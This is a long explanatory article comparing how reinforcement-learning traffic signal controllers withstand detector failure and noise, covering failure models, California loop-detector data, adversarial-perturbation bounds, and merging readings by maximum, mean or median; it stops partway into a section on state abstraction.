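# Sensor failure and detection noise in reinforcement-learning controllers: how state aggregation, dropout training, graph networks and policy ensembles compare

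## How a learned controller reads its sensors, and how sensors fail

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its decision rule to get higher scores. Researchers have trained controllers this way for traffic signals, power grids, robots and the hot plasma inside fusion devices. These controllers choose their actions from sensor readings, which can be faulty. In a sensor failure, a reading is absent or stuck and carries no information about the present. With detection noise, the reading still arrives but contains random error. A controller trained only on clean readings may handle either problem badly. Proposed remedies include merging several sensors into one input, training with some sensors switched off, sharing readings between neighbouring sites, combining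 several trained controllers, and estimating missing values before the controller acts.

Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from simulated traffic signals. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller for one intersection in Kuwait. In simulation, it cut average delay by 46% compared with a preset schedule and by 34% compared with signals that respond to vehicles by fixed rules. But Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, knew of no learned signal controller in use anywhere, and named unreliable detection as one of four obstacles to deployment. Three years later, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, still described the approach as largely undeployed.

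### One intersection, one decision at a time

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulates a junction where four roads meet, each with four incoming lanes. Each lane has a queue length, which gives sixteen numbers in all. The signal has four phases, each a set of movements that can safely have green together, such as two opposing straight-ahead flows. Every ten seconds the controller picks a phase, and a three-second yellow comes before any change.

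In reinforcement learning, the *state* is a description of the intersection at one moment, here the sixteen queues, often with the current phase added. The *action* is the choice of phase. The *reward* is a number that follows each action and measures how good the result was, such as the negative of the number of waiting vehicles. The *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. Queue length is the most common component of both states and rewards in this literature, according to a tally that Chen and colleagues cite.

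The best phase for the next ten seconds need not be the best for the next ten minutes, because today's green decides where tomorrow's queue builds up. The controller therefore ranks actions by their *Q-value*, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value.

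Suppose the four phases have Q-values of −410, −365, −520 and −380 in the current state. The greedy choice is the second phase, since −365 is the highest value. The size of the gap doesn't affect the choice, so the controller would still choose the second phase if the next-highest value were −366 instead of −380.

For a very small problem, a program could keep all the Q-values in a table. But if each of the sixteen lanes can hold between 0 and 20 vehicles, the intersection has 21¹⁶ possible states, more than 10²¹. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the queues as input and outputs one Q-value per phase. Training repeatedly moves those outputs towards the right-hand side of the formula, using the rewards that followed. The controller also has to try phases that it does not rank highest, to learn what they do. Rodrigues and Azevedo reduced the share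 of random choices from a half to a tenth over the first 1,000 steps. Some designs, including Alsaqabi's, train a network to output the policy directly instead of picking the highest Q-value, but both kinds of network can only use the numbers they receive as input.

### The controller receives an observation, not the state

So far we have treated the sixteen numbers as the state itself, but in practice they are sensor readings. A *partially observable* Markov decision process models this by having the true state s produce an observation o with probability Pr(o | s), and the controller receives only o. A healthy sensor is most likely to give a reading close to the true queue, while a dead sensor that outputs zero gives the same reading for every queue from 0 to 20. States that differ only in that queue then produce the same input, which is called state aliasing, and no policy that uses only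 the current readings can treat them differently.

In theory, a controller can handle this by keeping a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible true states that it updates at every step. If a sensor fails at 8:00 with eight vehicles in the lane, and the light stays red, the belief state at 8:01 should still give most of the probability to eight or more vehicles. Tracking these beliefs exactly takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues report that most work on learned signals uses the simpler framework, which assumes a fully observable state. The policy then treats the observation as the true state, and nothing in the formulas checks whether the two match. The same review cites a count in which 67% of papers on learned signals did not specify a data source for their inputs.

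A network of traffic signals is partially observable even when every sensor works. Nguyen and colleagues model each intersection as a separate controller with its own local observation, so each controller's input excludes the queue two junctions upstream by design. Sensor failure removes some of the local information as well.

### Loops, cameras, radar and reports from vehicles

The classic road detector is the inductive loop, a coil of wire in the road surface whose electrical properties change when a vehicle's metal body passes over it. Chen and colleagues rate loops as fairly cheap, accurate, and robust to weather and darkness, but highly vulnerable to wear. The equipment that processes and transmits the loop's signal can also fail. In *Health of California's Loop Detector System*, Rajagopal and Varaiya (2007) describe how a freeway loop's signal goes to a roadside cabinet, where a detector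 card and a controller turn it into vehicle counts, which a modem sends to a control centre over a telephone or radio link. Repair crews visited 3,192 loops in the Los Angeles district, mostly in the first half of 2006, and recorded a modem or card problem for 40%, a broken loop for 22% and missing parts for 17%.

California's traffic monitoring system, PeMS, sorts faulty detectors by their symptoms. Some send nothing, some report zero far too often, some stick at one non-zero value, and some register a vehicle almost permanently. These failures give a controller very different inputs, from false zeros that match an empty lane to constant detections that match a lane that never clears.

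Cameras and radar units sit above the road, and agencies increasingly install them where loops have failed, because staff can reconfigure them for other lanes or vehicle types. Bad weather degrades both, and video also loses accuracy at night and on fast roads. A tall vehicle can hide a short one from a camera. In ordinary conditions the difference from loops may be small. *Integrating Intersection Traffic Signal Data into a Traffic Monitoring Program*, a study for Georgia's transport department that ended in 2014, found video data comparable in quality to loop data. Fifteen-minute vehicle counts were more than 90% accurate at most sites, though at some intersections queues standing on the detection zone inflated the count. Misses and double counts partly cancel over fifteen minutes, but a controller that acts every ten seconds doesn't benefit from that averaging.

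Connected vehicles can transmit their own position and speed, which is more detailed information than a loop detector gives, but only equipped vehicles report. If one vehicle in ten transmits, a queue of eight has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no transmitter, and the lane then looks empty. Chen and colleagues conclude that such data must supplement ordinary detectors for now. Alsaqabi avoided the problem by using only aggregate counts from fixed roadway sensors.

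### How often road detectors fail

The best long-running measurements of sensor failure come from California's freeways. Rajagopal and Varaiya tracked the daily health of loop detectors in three districts from January 2005 to March 2007. On a typical day in 2005, only about 60% of the statewide network of 25,000 sensors gave reliable data. Caltrans, the state transport department, provides figures for twenty years later in its *District 07 Mobility Performance Report*, *District 04 Mobility Performance Report* and *District 11 Mobility Performance Report* (all 2025).

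| Freeway district | Failed on a given day, late 2005 | Nonoperational, second quarter of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco Bay Area (4) | 40% | 47.3% |
| Los Angeles and Ventura (7) | 35% | 76.8% |
| San Diego and Imperial (11) | 5% | 43% |

The detector inventory has changed since 2005, and the classification rules may have too, so the trend is less reliable than the level. The level also varies by place. In late 2005, Rajagopal and Varaiya found that 5% of sensors failed on a given day in the San Diego district, against 40% in the Bay Area. Upkeep probably explains much of this difference. Caltrans (2014) blamed its poor detector health on ageing equipment, construction, copper wire theft, and a maintenance staff that had not grown while the number of devices more than doubled. CBS News reported official estimates that about 20% of Utah's loops did not work and that freeway resurfacing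 had disabled about 75% of those around Austin, Texas.

These freeway failure rates do not transfer directly to traffic signals. A freeway loop counts as failed if its data never reach the control centre, and Rajagopal and Varaiya found that communication faults mattered a great deal. If every shortage of data packets was a communication fault, removing those faults would have raised the share of Bay Area sensors that worked throughout 2006 from 0 to 40%. A signal controller usually sits in a cabinet beside the intersection and does not need the long-distance link, so freeway rates probably overstate its data losses. However, the PeMS tests check only whether readings arrive and look plausible, so a detector that miscounts by a third can pass.

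Evidence on failure rates for signal detectors themselves is thin. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) describes how modern signal controllers log open loops, shorted loops and other detector faults as they occur. Its literature review found no follow-up research that explored those fault codes. The logs could be used to estimate a failure rate at intersections, but nobody seems to have done so.

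How long failures last matters as much as how common they are. Freeway loops often fail and then recover. In 2006 the median Bay Area loop, excluding those that never worked, switched between working and failed seven times per hundred days. Between 48% and 61% of outages, depending on the district, ended after a single day. Yet a quarter of the Bay Area's loops did not work at any point that year, and repair visits to permanently failed loops succeeded only about 5% of the time.

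### How experiments imitate failure

A simulator tracks every vehicle exactly, so researchers have to corrupt its readings to study sensor failure. The simplest method deletes each reading independently with a fixed probability at every step. At a 10% missing rate, an intersection with sixteen sensors loses an average of 1.6 readings per step, and all sixteen arrive in only 19% of steps. Most gaps are short because a missing sensor has a 90% chance of returning at the next step, so its last good value is a decent substitute.

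Real outages persist, and a two-state model captures that. Each sensor is either working or failed. At every step a working sensor fails with probability p, and a failed one recovers with probability q. In the long run, failures and recoveries must balance. If f is the failed share, then (1 − f) × p = f × q, which gives

f = p / (p + q)

Rodrigues and Azevedo used this burst model in a 2019 experiment, with p set to 1% and q to 5%. Each sensor is then down 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%, of the time. An outage ends with probability 5% at each step, so it lasts 1 / 0.05 = 20 steps on average, while a working spell lasts an average of 1 / 0.01 = 100 steps. With sixteen independent sensors, two or three are typically down at once, and all sixteen are working only about 5% of the time.

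Dividing both probabilities by ten leaves the share unchanged, because 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.005) is still about 17%, but the mean outage grows to 200 steps. In the original setting, 8% of outages last more than 50 steps; in the slower one, 78% do. Independent deletion at the same 17% rate would give gaps of 1.2 steps on average. The same missing rate can therefore describe three quite different problems, and a result that quotes only the rate omits how long the outages last. If a step is one ten-second decision, the mean outages in the two burst settings last a little over three minutes and about 33 minutes. Both are much shorter than the day-long failures in the California data, although daily records cannot show how many shorter failures occur.

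Rajagopal and Varaiya proposed the same two-state model for real loops and showed how to fit it from two measurements, the share of good days and the frequency of switching. But a single pair of probabilities implies one characteristic outage length. If 61% of outages end after one day, the mean should be about 1.6 days, which can't account for the loops that stay dead all year. A realistic population needs at least a mixture of intermittently failing sensors and permanently failed ones, and adding the second group would harm few tests, if any.

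Other failure models cover what bursts miss:

- **A long outage of one sensor.** Rodrigues and Azevedo also silenced a single sensor for two hours in the middle of a four-hour run. This resembles a cut wire that waits for a repair crew.
- **Additive noise.** The reading becomes the true queue plus a random error, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. Real errors often lean one way instead, as with the inflated counts in Georgia, and a zero-centred test does not cover a steady bias.
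- **Whole intersections without sensors.** Here every reading at a junction disappears together, either because of a shared fault such as lost power or because the city never installed detectors. Among permanently failed freeway loops in the Bay Area, about 100 roadside controllers had lost every loop, while about 600 had lost only some.
- **Vehicles without speed or position.** The detector registers that a vehicle is present, but the inputs for its speed or its place in the lane stay empty. Single loops work like this by nature, since measuring speed directly takes a pair of them.

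The experimenter must also choose a number to replace a missing reading. Many use zero, as Rodrigues and Azevedo did, but then the controller cannot distinguish a missing reading from an empty lane.

### The conventional controllers used for comparison

*Fixed-time control* follows a preset schedule. Engineers set the timings from past traffic counts, and the signal either repeats one plan all day or switches between a few plans at set times. It cannot respond to an unusual queue, but sensor failures don't affect it because it needs no sensors.

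*Actuated control* combines detectors with fixed rules. A phase gets a minimum green, arriving vehicles extend it, and it ends when traffic thins out or it reaches a maximum. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) warns in its detector handbook that a detector loop stuck in the "on" state extends the green to its maximum regardless of demand. If a loop no longer detects vehicles, the usual stopgap is to give the phase its maximum green every time, which can raise delay at the intersection by 50% or more.

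Sensor failures can affect hand-written rules as well as learned controllers. One such rule, *max-pressure control*, gives green to the movements with the largest difference between the upstream and downstream queues. Say one movement has 12 vehicles waiting and 9 on the road it leads into, while another has 7 waiting and 1 ahead. The differences are 3 and 6, so the second movement gets green despite its shorter queue. If the downstream sensor for the first movement fails and reads zero, that movement's difference rises from 3 to 12, and the rule sends vehicles towards a road that is already filling up.

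Fixed-time control is a natural baseline because its delay stays the same at any missing rate. A learned controller normally performs better at first, but its advantage shrinks as readings disappear. Its break-even failure rate is the missing rate or noise level beyond which it does worse than the fixed schedule. This rate depends on the schedule as well as the controller. Alsaqabi notes that real timings often come from outdated surveys. An outdated schedule is easy to beat, so the same learned controller will seem to tolerate more failures when compared with one than when compared with a schedule that engineers tuned to the traffic in the test.

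## How a wrong reading becomes a wrong decision

### A queue that never shows

If a signal controller with working detectors keeps a lane on red for too long, the queue grows, the reading rises, and the lane eventually gets green. A failed detector that reads zero breaks this feedback loop. The controller treats the lane as empty and keeps it on red. Vehicles keep arriving, but the reading stays at zero, so the controller does the same at the next decision.

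A simple controller that gives green to the approach with the longest queue can show the effect. Suppose two approaches have 12 and 5 vehicles waiting. At every step, one vehicle joins each queue, and then the green light lets up to three vehicles leave. With working sensors, the controller soon alternates between the approaches, and after 15 steps only two vehicles are waiting.

Suppose the first sensor fails at the start and reads zero. The controller serves the second approach and keeps serving it, because at least one vehicle has always arrived there by the next decision, which is more than the first sensor's reading of zero. The first approach never gets a green light, so its queue reaches 32 vehicles after 20 steps and 212 after 200.

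These are the mean outage lengths in the two burst settings of Rodrigues and Azevedo, which have the same missing rate. Adding up the first queue over every step gives 450 vehicle-steps of waiting in the short outage and 22,500 in the long one, so an outage ten times as long causes fifty times as much waiting. Once the sensor recovers, three vehicles leave per step while two arrive, so the intersection needs more than 200 steps to clear the longer queue.

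The direction of the error also matters. If the first sensor sticks at 20 instead of zero, the controller favours that approach until the second queue exceeds 20. The working sensor's reading then triggers a switch, so the second queue hovers around 20. With a sensor stuck at zero, by contrast, a queue grows for as long as the failure lasts.

A real street would fill up before the queue reached 212 vehicles. At seven metres per vehicle, a single-lane queue of that size would be about 1.5 kilometres long and would block other junctions. A learned controller also need not follow the longest-queue rule. It may have other inputs that reveal the neglect, such as the time since each phase last had green, which Rodrigues and Azevedo added because it does not depend on detectors. The loop is most dangerous when the controller has only one reading for a lane and no other information about it.

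### Unfamiliar inputs, near-ties and false rewards

Sometimes a false zero creates a combination of readings that a truly empty lane rarely would. Drivers who can choose between neighbouring lanes tend to even out the queues, so working sensors would hardly ever give readings of 14, 15, 13 and 0. A neural network learns its Q-values from the combinations that occur in training, and these don't determine its output for this one. Rodrigues and Azevedo expected a missing queue to produce a "totally unseen input state". When they exposed a controller to failures absent from its training, it became very unreliable.

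The sensor failures in that experiment both removed information and produced unfamiliar inputs, so the two effects are mixed together. Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They trained a controller on ordinary traffic, then simulated an incident that blocked lanes while every sensor kept working. The controller did much worse than one trained on incidents, and in extreme cases travel times almost tripled. A controller can therefore make bad decisions from accurate readings if it has never learned how to respond to them.

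Detection noise leads to wrong decisions in a different way, by changing the order of the Q-values. In the earlier example, the four phases have Q-values of −410, −365, −520 and −380. If errors in the readings lower the second value by 8 and raise the fourth by 8, the controller compares −373 with −372 and picks the fourth phase, which is 15 worse than the second by the correct values. More generally, if the errors move no Q-value by more than δ, the chosen phase is at most 2δ worse than the best one. Small errors can easily reverse the order of two nearly equal Q-values, but if the Q-values are accurate to begin with, each reversal does little harm. The harm becomes large when such mistakes recur at every step, or when the network is so sensitive to its inputs that miscounting one vehicle changes a Q-value greatly.

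Broken sensors can also corrupt training, because many designs calculate the reward from the same readings. Rodrigues and Azevedo's reward depends on how the squared queue lengths change from one step to the next. In the two-approach example, the reading drops from 12 to 0 when the sensor fails, so the squared queue appears to shrink by 144, and the controller is rewarded for whatever phase it had just chosen. For the next 20 steps, it receives no penalty for the growing queue. When the sensor recovers, the measured squared queue jumps by 1,024, and the controller is penalized for its latest choice rather than for the 20 steps of neglect that caused the jump.

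A simulator can avoid this by calculating the reward from the true queues but hiding them from the controller. Rodrigues and Azevedo do not say whether they did so. The problem is harder to avoid when a controller keeps learning on the street, one of the deployment options Nguyen and colleagues consider, because the detectors may supply the only measure of success.

### A limit on the lost reward

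Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved an upper limit on how much reward a policy can lose to wrong readings. Their framework, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, imagines an opponent who replaces the true state s with a false one, ŝ. The opponent must choose ŝ from an allowed set B(s), such as all readings within two vehicles of the truth. The controller acts on ŝ, but the traffic still evolves from s. Since the opponent always picks the most damaging reading, the limit also holds for milder errors within the same range:

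max [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α × max D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2 × [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × max |R|

V(s) is the policy's expected total discounted reward from state s with correct readings, and Ṽ(s) is the same total with the worst allowed readings. The maximum on the left is over all states, and the one on the right is over all states and all false readings allowed in them. γ is the discount factor, and max |R| is the largest possible size of a single reward. D is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If the policy chooses among four phases with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at the true reading, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 at the false one, D is 0.2.

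A policy whose action probabilities barely change within the error range therefore cannot lose much. A policy that ignores the readings, such as fixed-time control, has a D of zero and loses nothing when they are wrong, but it can still perform poorly.

The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 182. But the total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so no error could reduce it by more than 20. The bound is therefore informative only if D stays below 0.11 in every state. Zhang and colleagues also give a three-state example with γ = 0.99, in which the right action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the best policy has a value of 100. False readings can make that policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its value to zero. The loss is then 100, while the bound is 19,802.

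The bound is even less informative for a controller that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. It gives one phase a probability of 1 and the others 0, so D is either 0 or 1. If a permitted error changes the top choice in even one state, the bound jumps to the full α. An intersection with more than 10²¹ possible states almost certainly has a state where the top two Q-values are close enough for this to happen, though that state may never occur in practice. D also doesn't reflect how much worse the new choice is. Switching from a phase with a Q-value of −365 to one with −366 counts as much as switching to one with −520.

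Sensor failure also widens the error range. To cover a detector that drops to zero, B(s) must allow a queue of 20 to look like an empty lane, but a useful policy should treat those two cases differently. The theory therefore suits small, bounded errors better.

Even for small errors, the worst case says little about ordinary noise. Zhang and colleagues tested standard policies on three simulated robots, first with random errors and then with the most damaging errors they could find within the same range. The scores are average total rewards:

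| Simulated robot | Correct readings | Random errors | Most damaging errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors lowered the first two robots' scores by 8% and 3% and did not lower the third's. The most damaging errors lowered all three scores by more than three-quarters. Detector faults are not chosen to do the most damage, so the random column better indicates the effect of detection noise, although a persistent false zero can be much worse than random error.

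The bound has been more useful as a reason for a training method. Zhang and colleagues penalized the policy during training when its output changed too much within the error range. With one version of that penalty, the humanoid scored 6,074 under the most damaging errors instead of 884. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) uses the bound to derive its own, replacing D with a measure that is easier to compute for continuous actions.

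### The same failures in a larger network

A neglected queue can also spread beyond its own intersection. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) trained a controller on a network of 3 intersections and tested it there and on a network of 30. The controller chose each intersection's actions separately, as in Rodrigues and Azevedo's design. They adjusted traffic so that both networks had similar queues when the sensors worked. Sensor failures then increased delay more in the larger network.

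A plausible explanation is that queues spill back from one junction to the next. Roads in the synthetic networks that Shi and colleagues generated for their main experiments are 100 to 300 metres long. A single-lane queue of 32 vehicles takes up about 220 metres, which is longer than many of these roads, so it can block the junction behind. A bad decision at one junction can disturb several others in a large network, whereas vehicles in a small network soon leave the simulation.

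But the controller had trained on the small network, so the large one was unfamiliar as well as bigger. Matching the queues makes the starting points comparable, but failures could still do more harm when the controller is already outside its training conditions. Training a second controller on the 30-intersection network would have separated the effect of size from that of unfamiliarity.

The failure was also milder than that of a dead lane detector. Shi and colleagues assumed that the system always knows which lane a vehicle is in and that a failure removes only its speed and exact position. They replaced both missing values with zero. Because a speed of zero describes a stationary vehicle, this can make moving traffic look like a queue. A dead lane detector instead makes a queue look like an empty road.

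### Errors in the position of the leading vehicle

A more recent test found very little harm from noise. *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes each lane with six numbers. Four count the stopped, entering, departing and moving vehicles. The fifth is the distance from the end of the queue to the first moving vehicle, and the sixth is the number of vehicles close behind that vehicle. Zhang, Goel and colleagues trained their controllers without noise, then tested them on simulated road networks from Jinan and Hangzhou with a random error added to the first moving vehicle's position. The error came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, 20 or 30 metres.

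In the busiest Jinan scenario, 10-metre errors raised CoordLight's average travel time of 199 seconds by about 0.95%, or roughly 2 seconds, and 30-metre errors raised it by 2.34%, or roughly 5 seconds. Fixed-time control took 346 seconds in the same scenario, so noise would have had to raise CoordLight's travel time by 74% to make the two equal. The largest increase in any scenario was just over 2%.

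The result covers a narrow kind of error. Five of the six inputs, including the queue length, stayed exact, and no readings were missing. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about two seconds, less than the five seconds between decisions, so a typical error often has little bearing on which phase is best. Errors centred on zero also tend to cancel over time, and CoordLight's memory of earlier inputs could help smooth them out. The test shows that this controller doesn't need the leading vehicle's precise position. A camera that misses a third of the queue would be a much harder test.

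### Do detailed inputs make a controller more fragile?

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) state in their introduction that a controller becomes more sensitive to sensor failures as its state representation becomes more complex. They cite no source for this claim and do not test it. Their experiments concern traffic incidents, and they name sensor failures as a possible extension.

Those experiments contain some indirect evidence. On a grid of sixteen intersections, Nguyen and colleagues trained several controllers in normal traffic and then moved them to a scenario with incidents. Average travel time under IDQN, which uses detailed data on each lane, rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. Under MPLight, which condenses traffic into differences between upstream and downstream queues, it rose by only about 60 seconds. They attribute IDQN's increase to its reliance on detailed inputs.

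The pattern could have other causes, such as MPLight sharing one set of network weights across all intersections while IDQN trains each intersection independently. It also doesn't hold in every network. When the researchers tested the controllers on incidents without further training, IDQN's travel time increased more than MPLight's in three of five networks and less in the other two. All the sensors worked throughout, so the experiments measure how controllers perform in unfamiliar traffic, which is only part of what happens when a sensor fails.

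Having more inputs could make a controller either more or less vulnerable to missing readings. At a 10% missing rate, a controller with four independent inputs has at least one gap in 34% of steps, compared with 81% for the earlier example of sixteen sensors. But losing one input of sixteen may matter less than losing one of four, especially if the others carry overlapping information. Several inputs can also come from one sensor. CoordLight's six numbers per lane would typically come from the same camera, so they could all disappear together.

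Shi and colleagues' results with missing data are also mixed. As the missing rate rose from 20% to 60%, delay grew faster under a model that represents individual vehicles than under one that represents only lanes, but the vehicle-level model still had the lower delay at 60%.

A direct test would keep the learning algorithm fixed, change only the state representation, and make the same sensors fail each time. Zhang and colleagues came close in the CoordLight experiments, where they trained the same algorithm with six representations, from simple vehicle counts to a grid that marks which six-metre stretches of road are occupied. Their own representation, which uses six numbers, performed about as well as the grid. But they compared the representations using perfect readings, and tested only their own with noise.

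## State aggregation: merging several sensors into one input

A controller with one input per lane knows nothing about a lane once its detector fails. Rodrigues and Azevedo instead gave their controller one input per signal phase, which combines the readings from all the lanes that get green together. Merging readings like this is called state aggregation. Their rule takes the maximum, so the input for phase p is the longest queue among its lanes:

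s(p) = max q(l), over all lanes l with green in phase p

Taking the maximum lane queue for each phase reduces the sixteen lane queues at Rodrigues and Azevedo's intersection to four phase queues. This cuts the number of possible inputs from more than 10²¹ to 21⁴, or 194,481. They expected this reduction to speed up learning and the maximum to soften the effect of a failed sensor.

### How the maximum softens a false zero

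Suppose a phase serves two lanes with queues of 8 and 6. If the first sensor fails and reads zero, the input drops from 8 to 6, and the phase still looks busy. If the queues are 8 and 1, the same failure lowers the input from 8 to 1, and the phase looks almost empty.

If each sensor fails independently one sixth of the time, both fail at once 1/36 of the time, or about 3%. The merged input is still wrong whenever the sensor on the longest queue fails, which happens one sixth of the time, so merging makes errors smaller but no less frequent. With queues of 8 and 6, the input is too low by 0.5 vehicles on average. With queues of 8 and 1, the average error is 1.2 vehicles, only slightly less than the 1.3 for a single unmerged lane with a queue of 8.

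Another practical advantage of the maximum is that it works even when the failed sensor has not been identified, because a false zero can be the largest reading only if every other reading is also zero.

Merging also partly restores the feedback lost when a sensor fails. The hidden queue shares its green with a lane whose sensor still works, so when the visible queue grows, the phase gets green and both lanes discharge. This helps less if the hidden lane is busier. If two vehicles join it for every one that joins the visible lane, and the green lasts just long enough to clear the visible lane, only about half of the hidden lane's vehicles get through and its queue keeps growing.

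Merging protects the reward in the same way, because Rodrigues and Azevedo calculate it from the squares of the merged queues. If two lanes have queues of 8 and 6 and the first lane's sensor fails, the squared queue appears to fall from 64 to 36. Without the second lane, it would appear to fall from 64 to 0, a larger false improvement.

### The time since each phase last had green

The second safeguard is the time since each phase last had green, taken from the signal's own clock. Rodrigues and Azevedo expected this to help the controller share out green time when readings are unreliable and to prevent any phase from staying red indefinitely.

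The clock is useful because elapsed time predicts how many vehicles have arrived. In the base scenario, the busiest movement averages 219 vehicles per half hour, or 7.3 per minute. After three minutes on red, about 22 vehicles should be waiting, even if the detectors register none. A controller trained with detector failures can learn that a zero reading three minutes after the last green is suspicious.

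The estimate is rough, though. Demand for that movement has a standard deviation of 85 vehicles per half hour, so a three-minute wait could easily mean 13 vehicles or 30. The clock also resets after every green, even one too short to clear the queue, and it doesn't reflect a sudden surge, such as traffic leaving a concert.

Later designs include similar inputs. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026), for example, gives its controller the recent green state of each movement. But Rodrigues and Azevedo never tested their controller without the clock, so the clock's value under sensor failure remains unmeasured.

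### Failures that the maximum makes worse

The maximum protects against readings that are too low, but it passes on any reading that is too high. If one of four detectors sticks at 20, the whole phase appears to have a queue of 20, whatever the other three read. Merging also makes such errors more common. If each detector sticks high 2% of the time, independently of the others, a four-lane phase has at least one stuck detector about 8% of the time. Real detectors fail in both directions, so a test that uses only zeros covers only the failures that the maximum handles well.

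A reading stuck at its ceiling can also prevent learning. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent whose queue measurement stayed full whatever it did, so it never learned the value of giving green. Camera errors helped, because miscounted vehicles occasionally changed the reading and caused the agent to switch phases. With the maximum rule, a single full lane keeps the input for the entire phase at its ceiling.

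Ordinary detection noise also biases the maximum upwards, because the largest of several noisy readings usually has a positive error. If four lanes have equal queues and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two vehicles, the merged input is too high by about two vehicles on average. For two lanes, the bias is about one vehicle. A controller choosing between a four-lane phase and a two-lane phase will therefore tend to favour the four-lane phase, unless it learns to correct for the bias in training.

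The 3% figure assumed that sensors fail independently, but one device often covers several lanes, so a single fault can remove several readings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, model an intersection with one camera or radar unit per direction, each covering three lanes. Suppose a phase serves two lanes on each of two opposing roads, and each device fails one sixth of the time. With an independent sensor for each lane, the phase would lose all four readings less than 0.1% of the time. With one camera per road, it would lose them all about 3% of the time. If all four lanes were on the same road and shared one camera, the figure would be 17%, and merging would offer no protection against a camera failure. A power cut at the junction would remove all four readings in any of these layouts.

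### Mean and median

The table compares the maximum with the mean and the median, two other ways to merge readings, for four lanes with true queues of 8, 6, 5 and 1.

| Sensor condition | Readings | Maximum | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All working | 8, 6, 5, 1 | 8 | 5 | 5.5 |
| First reads zero | 0, 6, 5, 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| First two read zero | 0, 0, 5, 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Last stuck at 20 | 8, 6, 5, 20 | 20 | 9.75 | 7 |

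The maximum is most robust when two sensors read zero, and the median when one is stuck at a high value. With only two lanes, the mean and median are identical, so the median can differ from the mean only when there are at least three readings.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the *breakdown point*, the share of readings that can be arbitrarily wrong before the result becomes arbitrarily wrong. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single extreme value can shift it any distance. The median stays within the range of the correct readings as long as fewer than half of all readings are corrupted. Queue readings have a maximum, which limits the error in the mean. If readings lie between 0 and 20, one bad sensor among four can shift the mean by at most 5 vehicles.

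Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, compared the mean and the median as ways to combine a policy's predictions on simulated robot arms. The policy repeatedly predicts a short sequence of movements, so in the main setting seven or eight predictions overlap at most moments. The usual method takes their weighted mean. Jiang corrupted some of the camera images behind the predictions. In the 53,704 timesteps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the mean left it in 81% to 93% of timesteps. When exactly half were corrupted, the median also left the range most of the time.

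The median's advantage was smaller for a more ordinary failure. When Jiang blanked two of every seven camera frames, as a camera driver might when it fills missing images with zeros, the robot's success rate at moving a can into a bin fell from 100% to 51% with the mean and to 69% with the median. With four of every seven frames blank, the robot failed every time with either method. A policy given a blank image often proposes a movement that is wrong but not extreme, so taking the median doesn't filter it out.

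These results apply to sensors only when the merged readings measure the same thing. Jiang's predictions all concern one movement, so a prediction far from the others is probably wrong. But the lanes of a phase have different queues, and a reading far above the others may be a real queue that needs green most urgently. For lanes with queues of 14, 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 even when every sensor works. It might make sense to take the median of several detectors on the same lane, then the maximum across lanes, but few lanes have three independent detectors.

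The maximum, mean and median cannot remove an error that all the readings share. If glare makes every camera count three extra vehicles, each of them rises by three. Jiang proves that this holds for any merging rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs.

Using different kinds of data may help with shared errors. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) combines more than one source of traffic data, and its controller was less sensitive to missed vehicles than a max-pressure rule that used only queues. In that test, affected detectors missed 30% of vehicles, and raising the share of affected lanes from 10% to 50% increased delay only slightly under both controllers. The share of vehicles missed on each affected lane mattered much more. The increase may have been small because similar undercounts,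 unlike dead sensors, preserve the order of the queues. For example, queues of 10 and 6 vehicles would be counted as 7 and 4.2, so the first would still appear longer.

### What merging costs when every sensor works

Merging also discards information that the controller could use when all the sensors work. Queues of 12, 0, 0 and 0 give the same maximum as 12, 12, 12 and 12, although the second phase has four times as many vehicles waiting. The theory of *state abstraction* studies when a controller can treat different states as identical without losing much reward.

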